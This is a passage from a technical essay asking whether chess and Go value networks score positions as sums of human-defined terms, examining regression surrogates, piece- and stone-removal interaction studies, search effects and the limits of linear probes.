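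These results differ because dividends measure each effect from a fixed starting point, while the additive fit averages over positions. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) shows how to convert one description into the other. The method takes the table of four interaction values and moves the average of each row and column into the separate effects. For the rook and king, this leaves an interaction of +0.25 when the two facts agree (both true or both false) and −0.25 when they differ. An evaluation that rewards either fact leaves the same table with the signs reversed. The "both" and "either" evaluations therefore contain the same kind of interaction as AB, combined with separate effects of each fact.

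### Why the parts need limits

If the parts of a sum can depend on any number of inputs, every function is a sum. The Harsanyi dividends of all the subsets of a position's pieces add up exactly to its score:

f(N) = Σ_{S⊆N} I(S),

where N is the set of all n pieces. This is true of any evaluation, however complicated, because there are 2ⁿ subsets and 2ⁿ dividends. The starting position has 30 pieces besides the kings, which makes more than a billion dividends. Spinnato puts the practical limit for Shapley values at about 14 pieces besides the kings, which already have 16,384 possible combinations.

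Value networks are also additive in an empty sense. The last layer of a typical value head calculates

u = b + w₁h₁(x) + … + wₘhₘ(x),

and then applies a function such as tanh. The score u is a weighted sum of the features h₁ to hₘ, but each feature can be a nonlinear function of the whole board. One of them could be the product AB from the king example, or even the complete evaluation. Calling the network additive because of this layer would say nothing about whether it treats mobility and king safety separately.

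The claim that an evaluation is a sum of parts is informative only if it limits what the parts can be. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, contrast a full decomposition, which covers any function, with models that keep only a few of its components. A generalized additive model, for example, keeps the components that depend on one input, and a related type adds components for selected pairs of inputs. A researcher can test whether such a model matches an evaluation, and it may not. The inputs need limits too, since any evaluation is additive if its own score is one of the inputs.

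### Correlated terms

Even when a function is a sum, the credit for each term can be ambiguous if the terms are correlated. Material and mobility tend to rise together, because a side with more pieces usually has more moves. If two terms x₁ and x₂ were equal in every position, the scores x₁ + x₂, 2x₁ and 2x₂ would be identical, and one could not tell from such positions which formula the engine uses.

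Now suppose that the correlation is 0.8, that both terms have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and that the score is x₁ + x₂. Its variance is

1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6.

Each term's own variance contributes one unit, and their covariance contributes the other 1.6. The formula does not assign this shared part to either term.

The overlap can look like an interaction. When material is one unit above average, mobility is 0.8 above average in a typical position, so the average score is 1.8. One method that Fumagalli and colleagues describe, based on conditional averages, therefore gives material an effect of 1.8x₁ and mobility an effect of 1.8x₂. Together these effects count the overlap twice, so the method subtracts an "interaction" of 0.8(x₁ + x₂) to recover the true score, x₁ + x₂.

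Another method varies one term while sampling the other's values from all positions, ignoring the correlation between them. It recovers the terms' true weights of 1 and finds no interaction. But it relies on combinations that are rare or impossible, such as a side with almost no pieces and dozens of moves. A network's output for these may be unreliable.

Ferrere and colleagues remove the false interaction without breaking the correlation between the inputs. They require each interaction to be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller set of its own inputs, so the sum x₁ + x₂ stays a sum. Their uniqueness result assumes that every combination of input values can occur. Chess terms don't satisfy this condition. For example, a lone king never has more than eight moves.

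## How close to a sum of terms are the values that game networks output?

Researchers can compare a value network with a sum in two ways. They can fit a weighted sum of human concepts, called an additive surrogate, to the network's output over many positions and see how closely it matches that output. They can also remove pieces or stones from a single position and check whether the separate effects add up to the joint one. In the chess fits, material accounts for more of the output than any other term. The removal experiments find strong interactions in individual positions, although the chess versions measure a whole engine, including its search.

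### A weighted sum fitted to AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues fitted an additive surrogate to AlphaZero's value output v, in addition to probing its activations. The surrogate sees nothing inside the network. It receives only human concepts c₁ to cₙ, calculated from the position, and has to reproduce v from them:

v ≈ tanh(b + w₁c₁ + … + wₙcₙ).

The tanh determines the scale on which the concepts add. If we ignore draws, v = 2p − 1, where p is the probability of winning, and inverting the tanh gives ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), or half the log-odds. The surrogate therefore adds concepts on the log-odds scale, so v would not be a sum of concepts even if the surrogate fit perfectly. Lichess's formula makes centipawn advantages add on the same scale.

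McGrath and colleagues used 100,000 positions to fit the weights and 30,000 to test them, and repeated the fit for versions of the network saved during training. When the concepts were piece counts, the weights were close to the textbook values after 128,000 training steps. When the concepts were Stockfish's terms, material became important first, followed by king safety and mobility. Imbalance ended up with a small negative weight.

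In a joint fit, each weight measures how the output changes when one term rises and the others stay fixed. Stockfish calculates imbalance and material from the same piece counts, so the two terms overlap, and the negative weight may only correct for value already counted through the material weight. It therefore doesn't mean that the network treats a bishop pair as a drawback.

The weights also don't show how additive AlphaZero's value is. That requires a measure of fit, such as r², the share of the variation in the output that the surrogate explains. The section of the paper that describes this regression gives neither an r² nor a test error. A regression can produce sensible weights even when the weighted sum explains little of the output's variation. Suppose that a score equals three times the difference in knights plus a remainder uncorrelated with that difference. A least-squares fit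 gives the knights a weight of 3 whether the remainder makes up 1% of the variation or 90%.

The textbook values therefore show that, on average, an extra knight or rook raises AlphaZero's output by about as much as chess players would expect. They give little information about how much the effect varies between positions.

### Stockfish's two evaluations on the same positions

Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) report a measure of fit in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*. They used Stockfish 14.1, which still contained both the handcrafted evaluation and NNUE, and sampled 100,000 positions from a data set produced by Leela Chess Zero. For each position, they calculated both scores without search, along with the thirteen handcrafted terms. They then fitted a weighted sum of the terms to each score.

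To compare the terms, they applied the Shapley value to r², so a term's share is the average rise in r² when it is added to the regression. The share measures how much of the variation across positions the term helps to explain, not how much of any particular score comes from it.

| Term | Share of r², handcrafted evaluation | Share of r², NNUE |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.573 | 0.412 |
| Winnable | 0.147 | 0.187 |
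| King safety | 0.086 | 0.019 |
| Imbalance | 0.076 | 0.040 |
| Passed pawns | 0.045 | 0.055 |
| Mobility | 0.035 | 0.023 |
| Threats | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| Six other terms together | 0.026 | 0.009 |
| **Total** | **1.000** | **0.749** |

The shares in each column should add up to the r² of the regression with all thirteen terms. For the handcrafted evaluation they add up to 1, because that score is the sum of the terms. For NNUE they add up to about 0.75, but the paper's text states that the terms explain less than 50% of NNUE's variation. The two figures cannot describe the same regression, so the paper supports only the rough conclusion that a weighted sum of Stockfish's terms explains a substantial part of the variation in NNUE's output and leaves at least a quarter unexplained.

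The part that the surrogate misses need not come from interactions. NNUE could add up terms that differ from Stockfish's, and the surrogate would still fit badly. King safety may be an example. Pálsson and Björnsson argue that the network must assess attacks on the king well, since it evaluates such positions better than the handcrafted formula does, but that it does so in a different way. NNUE could also respond to things that the thirteen terms leave out, such as forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once. And it could combine the same terms non-additively.

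A second fit could separate the last possibility from the other two. It would use the same thirteen terms but add nonlinear functions of each term and products of terms to the weighted sum. Any gain in r² from the products on held-out positions would come from interactions among the terms.

The surrogate's fit also includes some interactions. The surrogate is a plain sum of thirteen terms only because Stockfish's developers built an interaction into one of them, "Winnable", which adjusts the evaluation for how winnable a position looks by an amount that depends on the other terms. "Winnable" is the second most important term in the table and accounts for a quarter of the r² that the shares for NNUE add up to.

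NNUE has both an additive and a nonlinear route from the board to the score. The additive route passes values for pieces on squares through a single linear layer, so it is a weighted sum of the network's input features. The other route uses nonlinear layers, and the program picks one of eight versions of these layers based on how many pieces are left. A surrogate with one set of weights has to average over all eight versions.

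In Pálsson and Björnsson's estimates, knights, bishops, rooks and queens lose value relative to a pawn as the endgame approaches, both in NNUE and in the handcrafted formula. NNUE's overall values for these pieces are slightly below the textbook ones, and the handcrafted formula's are slightly above.

These piece values depend a little on whether the fit minimises absolute or squared error. McGrath and colleagues minimised absolute error because they found that squared error systematically gave piece weights that were too low. Pálsson and Björnsson tried both and also got slightly lower values with squared error, but the comparison between the two evaluations came out the same. The choice would make no difference if the evaluation were exactly a sum of piece values, but squared error gives more influence to positions where the sum is far from the evaluation, for example when a player is a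 rook ahead but about to be checkmated.

### Removing one piece

Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026), in *PAWN*, define the value of a piece x in a position P as the change in an engine's score when the piece is there:

v(x) = E(P) − E(P without x).

This definition allows a simple test of whether the score is a sum over pieces. If each type of piece had a fixed value on each square, and the score were the sum of these values, removing a black bishop from g7 would change the score by the same amount in every position. A table with about 600 entries, one for each colour, type and square, would then predict every piece's value without error.

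Tang and colleagues built something close to this table as a baseline for their own model. It is a small neural network that receives only a piece's colour, type and square. They took about 12 million piece values from classical games that grandmasters played in 2023, trained the network on 80% of the games and tested it on the rest. Its average error was 77.99 centipawns. Two variants, one smaller and one with extra inputs calculated from the square, had errors of 78.23 and 78.06, so the baseline's accuracy seems to be limited by the information it receives, not by its size.

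An error of 78 centipawns is large, because 59% of the pieces in these data are pawns, whose median value is about 154 centipawns (a knight's is about 505). The engine's scores are therefore far from a fixed sum over pieces on squares.

The full model also receives a 512-number summary of the whole board, produced by a network trained to compress and reconstruct positions. Adding this summary reduces the error by 16%, to 65.45 centipawns. On a second data set, from games played by former world champion Magnus Carlsen, the error falls from 83.19 to 72.67 centipawns.

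A piece's value could depend on the other pieces much more than the 16% indicates, because the summary omits whose turn it is and the model may miss interactions that are present in the scores. Some of the remaining error is also noise, because Stockfish can return different scores for the same position when it runs on several processor cores.

The model can give the same piece on the same square very different values depending on the rest of the position. It values a black bishop on g7 at 453 centipawns in one position, where the bishop faces a solid chain of white pawns, and at 950 in another, where it controls an open diagonal and plays a key part in Black's attack on a white pawn on c3. The baseline has to value both bishops at 539. The model's values are predictions, not changes measured by removing the bishops. The gap between them is over seven times the model's average error, so a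 real difference is likely, though the model's errors in unusual positions may be well above average.

The values depart from a sum of terms partly because of the scale of the score. Averaged over all positions, Tang and colleagues' values for knights and bishops are 3.29 and 3.54 pawns, close to the traditional ones. But their value for a rook is 3.77 pawns, and for a queen 5.14. An earlier DeepMind estimate that they quote, based on how piece counts relate to AlphaZero's predicted results, is 5.63 for a rook and 9.5 for a queen.

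Tang and colleagues suggest that the values are low because Stockfish 15.1 changed its scores to reflect the chances of winning, drawing and losing. A player who has lost the equivalent of a knight has probably lost the game already, so losing more changes the score less. Removing a queen, unlike removing a pawn, takes the score far into this flat part of the scale. A different scale might restore the queen's value, but it could not give the two bishops on g7 the same value if removing them really changes similar starting scores by such different amounts.

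Spinnato uses Shapley values, on a scale of winning probability, to value the pieces in individual positions. In one position, a white rook on b2 has a value of 0.56 and a black rook on b5 only 0.32, which Spinnato attributes to the pawns that hem in the black rook. This example is weaker evidence of an interaction than it seems, since a table with a separate value for each square could also rate the two rooks differently.

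Another of Spinnato's positions is harder to reconcile with a sum. A white pawn on f4 has a value in Black's favour because, in several of the positions that the method generates by removing other pieces, the pawn blocks a checkmate by White. An extra pawn normally helps its owner, but this one hurts White because of where the other pieces stand.

### What search adds

Both of these chess studies used Stockfish's scores after a search. Tang and colleagues searched each position to a depth of 20, and Spinnato gave Stockfish five seconds for the original position and a tenth of a second for each altered one. Their results therefore reflect both the network and the search, and search can create interactions even when the evaluation has none.

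Take an engine that only counts material and looks one move ahead. White is to move and attacks a black knight and a black bishop, both undefended and each worth three pawns. Material is otherwise level. From White's point of view, the scores are:

| Black pieces present | Material count | Score after White's best move |
|---|---|---|
| Knight and bishop | −6 | −3 |
| Knight only | −3 | 0 |
| Bishop only | −3 | 0 |
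| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The two-way contrast for the material count is −6 + 3 + 3 + 0 = 0, so the count is exactly additive. After the search, the contrast is −3 − 0 − 0 + 0 = −3, an interaction as large as the value of a piece. White can capture only one of the two on the next move, so the second attacked piece is worth more to Black than the first. A search to depth 20 repeatedly takes the best move for each side, which could turn a completely additive evaluation into a score with many interactions.

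The altered positions are also a problem because removing only a queen produces a position unlike most of those a network learns from. An unexpected score may then come from the network's unreliability on such positions rather than from the way it combines pieces in ordinary play. The risk is greater for Spinnato's method, which removes many pieces at once, than for that of Tang and colleagues, which removes one at a time.

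Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their definition ignores interactions between pieces, even though removing one piece can change what the others are worth. A full test would remove two pieces at once and compare the effect with the sum of their separate effects, using the network's output before any search.

### Regions of a Go board

Researchers have come closer to such a test in Go, where two players place black and white stones to surround territory. Ling, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining AlphaGo*, studied the value network of ELF OpenGo, an open-source version of AlphaGo Zero. They used its output just before the final step that turns it into a probability, and approximated this output by

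y ≈ α₁y₁ + α₂y₂ + … + αₙyₙ.

Each yᵢ comes from a smaller network that takes only one region of the board as input. One version has four overlapping regions of 13 by 13 points, and another has nine of 10 by 10. The value would be a sum over regions if the weights αᵢ were constant, but another network calculates them from all the regions together, so what happens in one corner can change how much another corner counts. The weights resemble Berliner's application coefficients, except that nothing forces them to change slowly.

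Ling and colleagues used the approximation to find which stones work together with a newly placed one, and compared the results with the judgements of strong amateur players. The similarity was 0.3633 on a scale where 1 means identical, and the players rated the results 3.7 out of 5 on average. These figures measure agreement with the players, not how well the regional networks reproduce the value or how much worse constant weights would have done.

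More recently, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) mapped connections between groups of stones across the whole board in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*. They added a stone at a random empty point and recorded how the engine KataGo's forecast of who will own each area changed. They linked two groups if their forecasts tended to shift together. Such a link does not show a departure from a sum of terms, because one new stone can make two groups safer at the same time and the gains may still add up. The forecasts also come from a short search rather than directly from the network.

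### Ten stones at a time

Zhou and colleagues measured interactions among individual stones, using KataGo's value network without search. In each position they chose five white and five black stones and left the rest of the board unchanged. For each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets of these ten stones, they removed the chosen stones outside the subset and recorded the network's log-odds that White would win.

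If the network added up the effects of the ten stones, a constant and ten numbers would reproduce all 1,024 outputs. Zhou and colleagues found that 80–85% of the possible interactions were negligible in their first analysis, and that more than 90% were small in a revised analysis of 50 positions. A typical position still needed about 100 to 250 interactions, ten to twenty-five times as many as the ten single-stone effects in a sum. Having few interactions also doesn't make a function additive, since a function made up of a single interaction among all ten stones is as sparse as possible but not at all additive.

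The count covers only interactions among the ten chosen stones, because the other stones always stay on the board. If one of the ten matters only because of a stone outside the ten, its effect looks like a separate contribution.

The revised analysis corrects for the way the log-odds level off when one colour has many more stones left than the other, because this alone can produce an interaction between stones. Suppose the output depends only on White's lead in stones, and a lead of one raises the log-odds by 1.0 and a lead of two by 1.5. Two white stones then have an interaction of 1.5 − 1.0 − 1.0 + 0 = −0.5, wherever they are on the board.

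Zhou and colleagues therefore subtract an offset for each possible lead among the ten stones, from a black lead of five to a white lead of five. Each offset starts at the average log-odds of all boards with that lead, and the fitting procedure then adjusts it to weaken the interactions. In the example, offsets of 1.0 and 1.5 would remove the −0.5 completely.

This correction makes sense for finding shapes that Go players can learn from, since the levelling off has nothing to do with shape. But the network's output is still the interactions plus the offset, and the offset is a curved function of the number of stones, so it is not a sum over stones. The correction moves this departure from additivity into a separate term, so the count of interactions no longer includes it.

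### How much sparsity the fit imposes

The fitting procedure itself favours a sparse result. Ordinary interactions, the Harsanyi dividends, take effect only when all the stones in a set are on the board. Zhou and colleagues call these AND interactions and add OR interactions, which take effect when at least one stone in the set is on the board. Adding OR interactions shortens the description, because one OR interaction among five stones replaces 31 dividends.

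Ten stones have 1,023 possible interactions of each kind, so the procedure has 2,046 unknown numbers to match 1,023 differences in output. Many combinations match them equally well, and the procedure looks for the one with the smallest total strength. By a standard result in linear programming, such a problem has a solution with no more nonzero numbers than equations. At least half of the interactions could therefore be exactly zero even if the network's outputs were random.

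The procedure also lets each output shift by up to 0.38 in log-odds, enough to turn a 50% chance of winning into 59%. Zhou and colleagues have a good reason to allow this, because an interaction among ten stones adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs, which makes independent noise in them 32 times as large. They set the limit at a hundredth of the average strength of the strongest 1% of interactions before fitting, so that average was about 38. Log-odds of 38 would mean near certainty, so the original interactions must largely cancel one another. Still, a shift that removes noise can also remove weak but real interactions. An optional penalty discourages interactions among six or more stones.

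Zhou and colleagues count an interaction as strong if it exceeds 15% of the strongest one in the position, so one exceptionally strong interaction can make many others count as weak.

In the paper's check, the sum of the interactions closely matches the network's output on all 1,024 boards. But that sum includes every interaction, strong or weak, so it matches by construction, apart from the permitted shifts. The check therefore doesn't show that the 100 to 250 strong interactions are enough to reproduce the output. A useful control would be to shuffle the 1,024 outputs among the boards and rerun the procedure. If the shuffled data required many more strong interactions, the difference would measure how much of the sparsity comes from the network.

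None of this weakens the evidence against a plain sum, because the procedure still leaves far more interactions than a sum over ten stones would allow, even though it favours few and weak ones.

### Averages and single positions

The regression on NNUE can fit well on average and still be far off in a given position. With an r² of 0.75, the typical error is half the standard deviation of the network's scores, since √(1 − 0.75) = 0.5. If that standard deviation were two pawns, the regression would typically be off by one pawn, which is often the difference between a draw and a win. With an r² of 0.50, it would be off by about 1.4 pawns.

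Pálsson and Björnsson also examined the largest disagreements, positions in which NNUE and the handcrafted evaluation clearly favored opposite sides. Many involved forks, attacks on the king or pawns about to promote. In several, the handcrafted formula overrated a rook or queen that could immediately attack the king, while NNUE gave a more realistic score. King safety accounts for only 0.019 of the r² in the fit to NNUE, but it can decide the evaluation of a single position.

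A weighted sum is a fair summary of how chess networks score positions in general, largely because material varies so much between positions and matters in nearly all of them. For single positions, the best evidence about a network without search comes from Go, where KataGo's output depends on many combinations of stones. The chess examples also suggest that combinations matter, but their scores were taken after a search, so they can't show how much of the bishop's extra value on g7 comes from the network and how much from the moves Stockfish searched.

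## Does a linear probe for one term assume that the network adds terms up?

A linear probe for mobility assumes only that a weighted sum of one layer's activations can reproduce the mobility score. It doesn't assume that the network adds mobility to other terms, so it can succeed whatever later layers do with mobility. Successful probes for mobility, king safety and other terms are therefore not evidence that the network scores a position by adding those terms up, as Stockfish's handcrafted evaluation did.

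### Three separate claims

That conclusion runs together three claims:

- Each term is readable, meaning that a weighted sum of a layer's activations closely matches it.
- The network's output is close to a weighted sum of the terms.
- The network computes each term and then adds the results.

Linear probes test only whether a term can be read from a network's activations. The regressions on the outputs of AlphaZero and NNUE tested whether the output is close to a weighted sum of the terms. Neither method shows that a network computes the terms separately and adds them.

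A network with four units illustrates the difference. Let A be +1 if White has better mobility and −1 if Black does, and let B be the same for king safety. Each unit stands for one combination of A and B, and only the unit for the current combination is on, much like an entry in one of Samuel's signature tables.

| A | B | Unit that is on | Output of network 1 | Output of network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
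| +1 | +1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 4 | −2 | 1 |

Weights of +1, +1, −1 and −1 on the four units give A, and weights of +1, −1, +1 and −1 give B, so a linear probe can read both terms perfectly. Network 1 weights the same units by 2, 0, 0 and −2 and outputs A + B. Network 2 weights them by 1, −1, −1 and 1 and outputs the product AB. The two networks have identical activations in this layer, so no probe on it can distinguish them. Even network 1 outputs the sum without computing A or B as an intermediate step.

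### A layer that holds only the total

A probe can also get a respectable score for a term that the layer doesn't hold separately. Suppose that a layer contains a single number, the total

T = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₖ,

where the k terms are independent and have the same variance σ². A probe for the total scores r² = 1. The best guess for any one term is T/k, plus a constant, and its score is

r² = Cov(t₁, T)² / (Var(t₁) Var(T)) = σ⁴ / (σ² · kσ²) = 1/k.

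With four terms, each probe explains a quarter of its term's variation, although nothing in the layer distinguishes mobility from king safety.

If the terms are independent but have different variances, each one's score is its share of the total variance:

r²ᵢ = Var(tᵢ)/Var(T).

For example, if material has a variance of 6, mobility 2, and king safety and threats 1 each, the four probes score 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. A probe score of 0.6 would then be evidence that the layer holds threats separately, but not that it holds material separately. In the regression on Stockfish's handcrafted score, material accounted for 0.57 of the r², so its baseline is probably high.

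Correlated terms raise the baseline further. If two terms again each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, their total has a variance of 3.6. Each term's covariance with the total is 1.8, so the score is 1.8²/3.6 = 0.9. The probes for both terms would look excellent even though both were recovering only the total.

In a layer that holds only the total, the predictions for all the terms rise and fall together. Researchers could test for such a layer by subtracting from each term the part that the total predicts, then fitting a probe to what is left. The probe would score zero in this layer and more than zero in a layer that holds the term in some other form. For a value network, the network's own output before the tanh should replace Stockfish's total, because it's the only summary of the position that the network is certain to compute.

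A layer of this kind is an extreme case, but training pushes some networks towards it. *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression* (2024) reports that, in networks trained to predict numbers, the last layer's activations shrink towards as many dimensions as there are numbers to predict, so towards one dimension for a single output. Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, found the same in several upper layers, including those of a network that estimates people's ages from photographs. It happened only with weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training.

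Neither paper tests a chess network. AlphaZero's 20 blocks also feed the policy head, which needs far more than one number to choose between moves, so the blocks can't reduce a position to a single number. If a network outputs only a value, its last layers don't have to keep the terms separate.

### Why the probes' weights add up anyway

Suppose a researcher fits probes for all the terms and for the total, and finds that the terms' weights add up exactly to the total's weights. This looks like evidence that the network adds terms, but it follows from the way least squares works. With Z for the table of activations (one row per position) and c for the list of a term's values, both with their averages subtracted, the probe's weights are

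w = (ZᵀZ)⁻¹Zᵀc.

The formula for a linear probe's weights is linear in the term's values. If the probes for c₁ and c₂ have weights w₁ and w₂, the probe for the total c₁ + c₂ must therefore have weights w₁ + w₂. The same would be true if the network were untrained, or if thirteen columns of random numbers replaced the terms and their sum replaced the total.

Ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squared weights, keeps this property. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, give the weight along each principal direction of the activations (the uncorrelated directions in which they vary) as

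w = cov / (variance + λ/n),

where cov is the covariance of that direction with the target, λ is the strength of the penalty and n is the number of examples. Covariances add, so the weights add too, as long as every term gets the same λ.

McGrath and colleagues used a different penalty, on the absolute size of the weights, which makes a probe sparse by setting many weights to exactly zero. With this penalty, the weights for separate terms don't add up to the weight for their total. For a single activation with a variance of 1, the penalty moves the least-squares weight towards zero by λ/2 and stops at zero. With λ = 0.01, a term needs a covariance above 0.005 with the activation to get a nonzero weight. If three terms each have a covariance of 0.004, they all get a weight of zero, but their total has a covariance of 0.012 and gets a weight of 0.007. A probe can then read the total slightly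 from an activation that seems to carry none of the three terms. McGrath and colleagues also chose λ separately for each concept, which would stop the weights from adding up even in ridge regression.

Leaving out the penalty would restore the addition, but it can produce misleading probes. Without λ, the formula divides by the variance alone, so a tiny accidental covariance gets a large weight wherever the activations hardly vary. Emneby and colleagues tested this on the language model Llama 2, with probes for the birth years of named people. The unpenalised probe predicted the years best on its training data. They then replaced one person's activation along the probe's direction with another's, to see whether the model's answer moved towards the second person's birth decade. The error was 13.7 with the unpenalised probe, the same as for changing nothing, and 7.1 with a suitable ridge penalty.

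### The engine's terms as targets

Researchers who probe for mobility, king safety and threats have already accepted Stockfish's way of dividing up a position. This is a stronger objection to this kind of probing than the charge that probes assume addition. Each probe measures only how well the network fits Stockfish's division, so the results can't include a concept that researchers didn't choose as a target.

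Successful probes don't remove this objection, because if a probe can read each of two terms, another can read any weighted combination of them. If one weighted sum of activations gives mobility and another gives king safety, adding the two sets of weights gives mobility plus king safety, and subtracting them gives the difference. Programmers who had built their evaluation from the sum and the difference would find both in the network, with evidence just as good as ours for mobility and king safety.

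McGrath and colleagues call the choice of Stockfish's terms arbitrary, because other engines, other versions of Stockfish and individual grandmasters would judge positions differently. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* says that studying a machine through existing human knowledge is a bias that limits what researchers can discover.

A network trained on records of Othello games shows how much the division matters. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white disc were only 62–75% accurate, while probes for whether the disc belonged to the player to move or to the opponent reached 99% in a middle layer. Both distinctions describe the same board, but someone who had tested only for black and white might have concluded that the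 network had no simple record of it.

Stockfish's list of terms is also only one of many workable ways to describe a chess position. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, had eight language models write yes-or-no tests that come out true more often in winning positions than in losing ones. They kept 192 tests, between 11 and 44 from each model. Most of the models included a test for material advantage, but one required a lead of two pawns where others required one, and another added 0.4 of a pawn for having two bishops, which combines what Stockfish splits into material and imbalance. These tests describe positions, so they are not evidence of what a chess network computes internally.

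The sparsity penalty gives a partial answer because, unlike least squares, it favours terms that a probe can read from a few activations over combinations that need many. If mobility and king safety each had a small group of units, a sparse probe would need fewer activations to read either term than to read their sum or difference. McGrath and colleagues take the success of sparse probes as a sign that parts of the network specialise in ways that match human concepts to some degree. To show that Stockfish's division fits better than others, they would have to run the same probes on other divisions and compare the scores.

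### What the probes found in AlphaZero

For each concept, McGrath and colleagues fitted a separate probe at every block of the network and at many points during training. The probe's weights w and constant b minimise

(1/N) Σₙ (w·zₙ + b − cₙ)² + λ‖w‖₁ + λ|b|,

where zₙ is the list of 16,384 activations for position n, cₙ is the concept's value there, and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. They tried λ = 0.003, 0.006 and 0.01 and kept whichever worked best on a separate set of 30,000 positions. For yes-or-no concepts they used logistic regression and rescaled the accuracy, so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1. They also fitted probes to the input planes, to an untrained network and to random targets, which scored zero everywhere.

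The probe for Stockfish 8's total score reached an r² above 0.75 after ten blocks, from 64,000 training steps onwards. This is the clearest success for any complex concept, but it provides little evidence about the individual terms. AlphaZero and Stockfish are both strong, so their evaluations favor the same side in most positions, and a layer that held only AlphaZero's own estimate of who is ahead could predict much of Stockfish's total. It could also predict part of every term that correlates with winning. The three controls don't measure this part, because none of them contains an estimate of who is ahead.

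The probes predicted Stockfish's threats term less well than its total score. One possible reason is that AlphaZero values threats differently. McGrath and colleagues suggest another, that the network may spread information about threats over so many units that a probe with a sparsity penalty misses some of it. The probes did well on more specific concepts, including whether a player can capture the opponent's queen and whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move. The network therefore has much of the information about threats, even where Stockfish's summary of them is hard to recover.

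Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, repeated the method on openly available Leela Chess Zero networks with the same design as AlphaZero's. They found strikingly similar results for yes-or-no concepts such as doubled pawns and threats to the queen, but didn't test Stockfish's numerical terms.

### White's score minus Black's

Linear probes may have trouble with some terms partly because the terms are labelled as White's score minus Black's, while AlphaZero's input always shows the board from the side of the player to move. White's lead in material therefore equals the mover's lead when White is to move, and minus the mover's lead when Black is. A weighted sum of the input planes can't switch sign depending on who is to move. The Othello probes for black and white discs had a similar problem.

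Each side's own score can be easy to predict even when the difference is not. White's score can be written as m + d and Black's as m − d, where m is the part they share (both sides have many pieces early in the game and few at the end) and d is half of White's lead. If m has a variance of 0.9, d has a variance of 0.1 and the two are independent, a linear probe on a layer that encodes only m can predict each side's score with an r² of 0.9, but its r² for the difference, 2d, is zero.

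McGrath and colleagues' results for a plain piece count fit this pattern. Their probes predicted each player's count at every layer, including the input, but predicted the difference between the two counts only after training. McGrath and colleagues attribute this to the sparsity of the probes, which may also have contributed.

*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the concept-discovery paper, shows a similar gap in AlphaZero's late layers. It uses sparse vectors, with the constraint that they should score positions higher when a concept is more present. For Stockfish's bishop term, the vectors for Black's side alone satisfied 90–100% of these constraints, but those for White's score minus Black's satisfied only 40–80%.

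### Positions where a queen can be taken

McGrath and colleagues also looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total was most wrong. Using the probe after block 10 of the fully trained network, they picked out the 0.05% of test positions with the largest errors, or about 15 of 30,000. In twelve of these, the probe's prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all twelve White could take Black's queen.

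Most of these positions occur in the middle of a queen exchange. Stockfish's search continues past such a position, but AlphaZero's may stop there and use the network's evaluation, so the network has to account for the coming capture.

The errors therefore show what the probe detects. McGrath and colleagues fitted it to Stockfish's static score, but the closest match in AlphaZero's activations was a quantity that includes captures about to happen. This quantity agrees with Stockfish's score in most positions but differs from it systematically. Examining the largest errors can sometimes distinguish Stockfish's concept from a similar one when an r² above 0.75 can't. This was the first concept, block and training step that McGrath and colleagues tried, so they hadn't searched for a good example.

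### Terms that fade with depth

In well-trained networks, the probe scores for threats, material and imbalance peak in an early layer and then drop sharply. McGrath and colleagues offer two explanations. The network may use the information for further calculations and then discard it, or it may keep it in a nonlinear form that a linear probe misses. They think these concepts are probably intermediate results, which later layers use but which don't feed directly into the value or the choice of move. In the 2022 version of the paper, they add that probes can't recover imbalance at all from the last of the 20 blocks. This fits the very small weight of imbalance in their regression on the value output.

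A third possible explanation is that a later layer spreads the term over more units. The penalty would then lower the sparse probe's score, even though an unrestricted weighted sum would still recover the term.

The drop doesn't show how the network combines the terms. The network would lose material as a separate quantity if it added material to the other terms and kept only the total, or if it multiplied material by something else and kept only the product. To tell these apart, one would have to compare the late scores with the baseline for a layer that holds only the total. A sum should lower each term's score to that baseline, which is the term's share of the total, while a product could lower the scores much further, even to zero.

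Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a more general decline in a different network, a transformer with 270 million parameters and 18 layers that plays at grandmaster level without search. They probed for six of the themes in the Strategic Test Suite, a set of 1,500 positions labelled by experts. The six included control of the centre and knight outposts (advanced squares where a knight is hard to drive away). The probes were up to 85% accurate in the early layers, but typically only 50–65% accurate by layer 15. Guessing would give about 50% on balanced data.

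Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers, which make the network strong, drift away from human concepts. The probes do perform worse on deeper layers, but the set-up suggests a simpler reason for some of the decline. The network's input includes a candidate move, and the activations were recorded for the move the network preferred. Two of the six themes are pawn advances, one on the a-, b- and c-files and the other on the f-, g- and h-files. If the preferred move advances the f-pawn, a probe on an early layer can do well just by detecting that move. Later layers need to keep only how good the move is. The paper gives no results for an untrained network, which would have shown how much the probes could get from the input alone.

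Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on 240 positions from Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the pieces' starting squares so that memorised openings don't help. Their sparse probes lost 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the theme. They take this as a sign that the network relies on memorised patterns. But they had fitted these probes only to ordinary chess, so the probes may have relied on its patterns even if the network did not.

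### Linear and stronger probes

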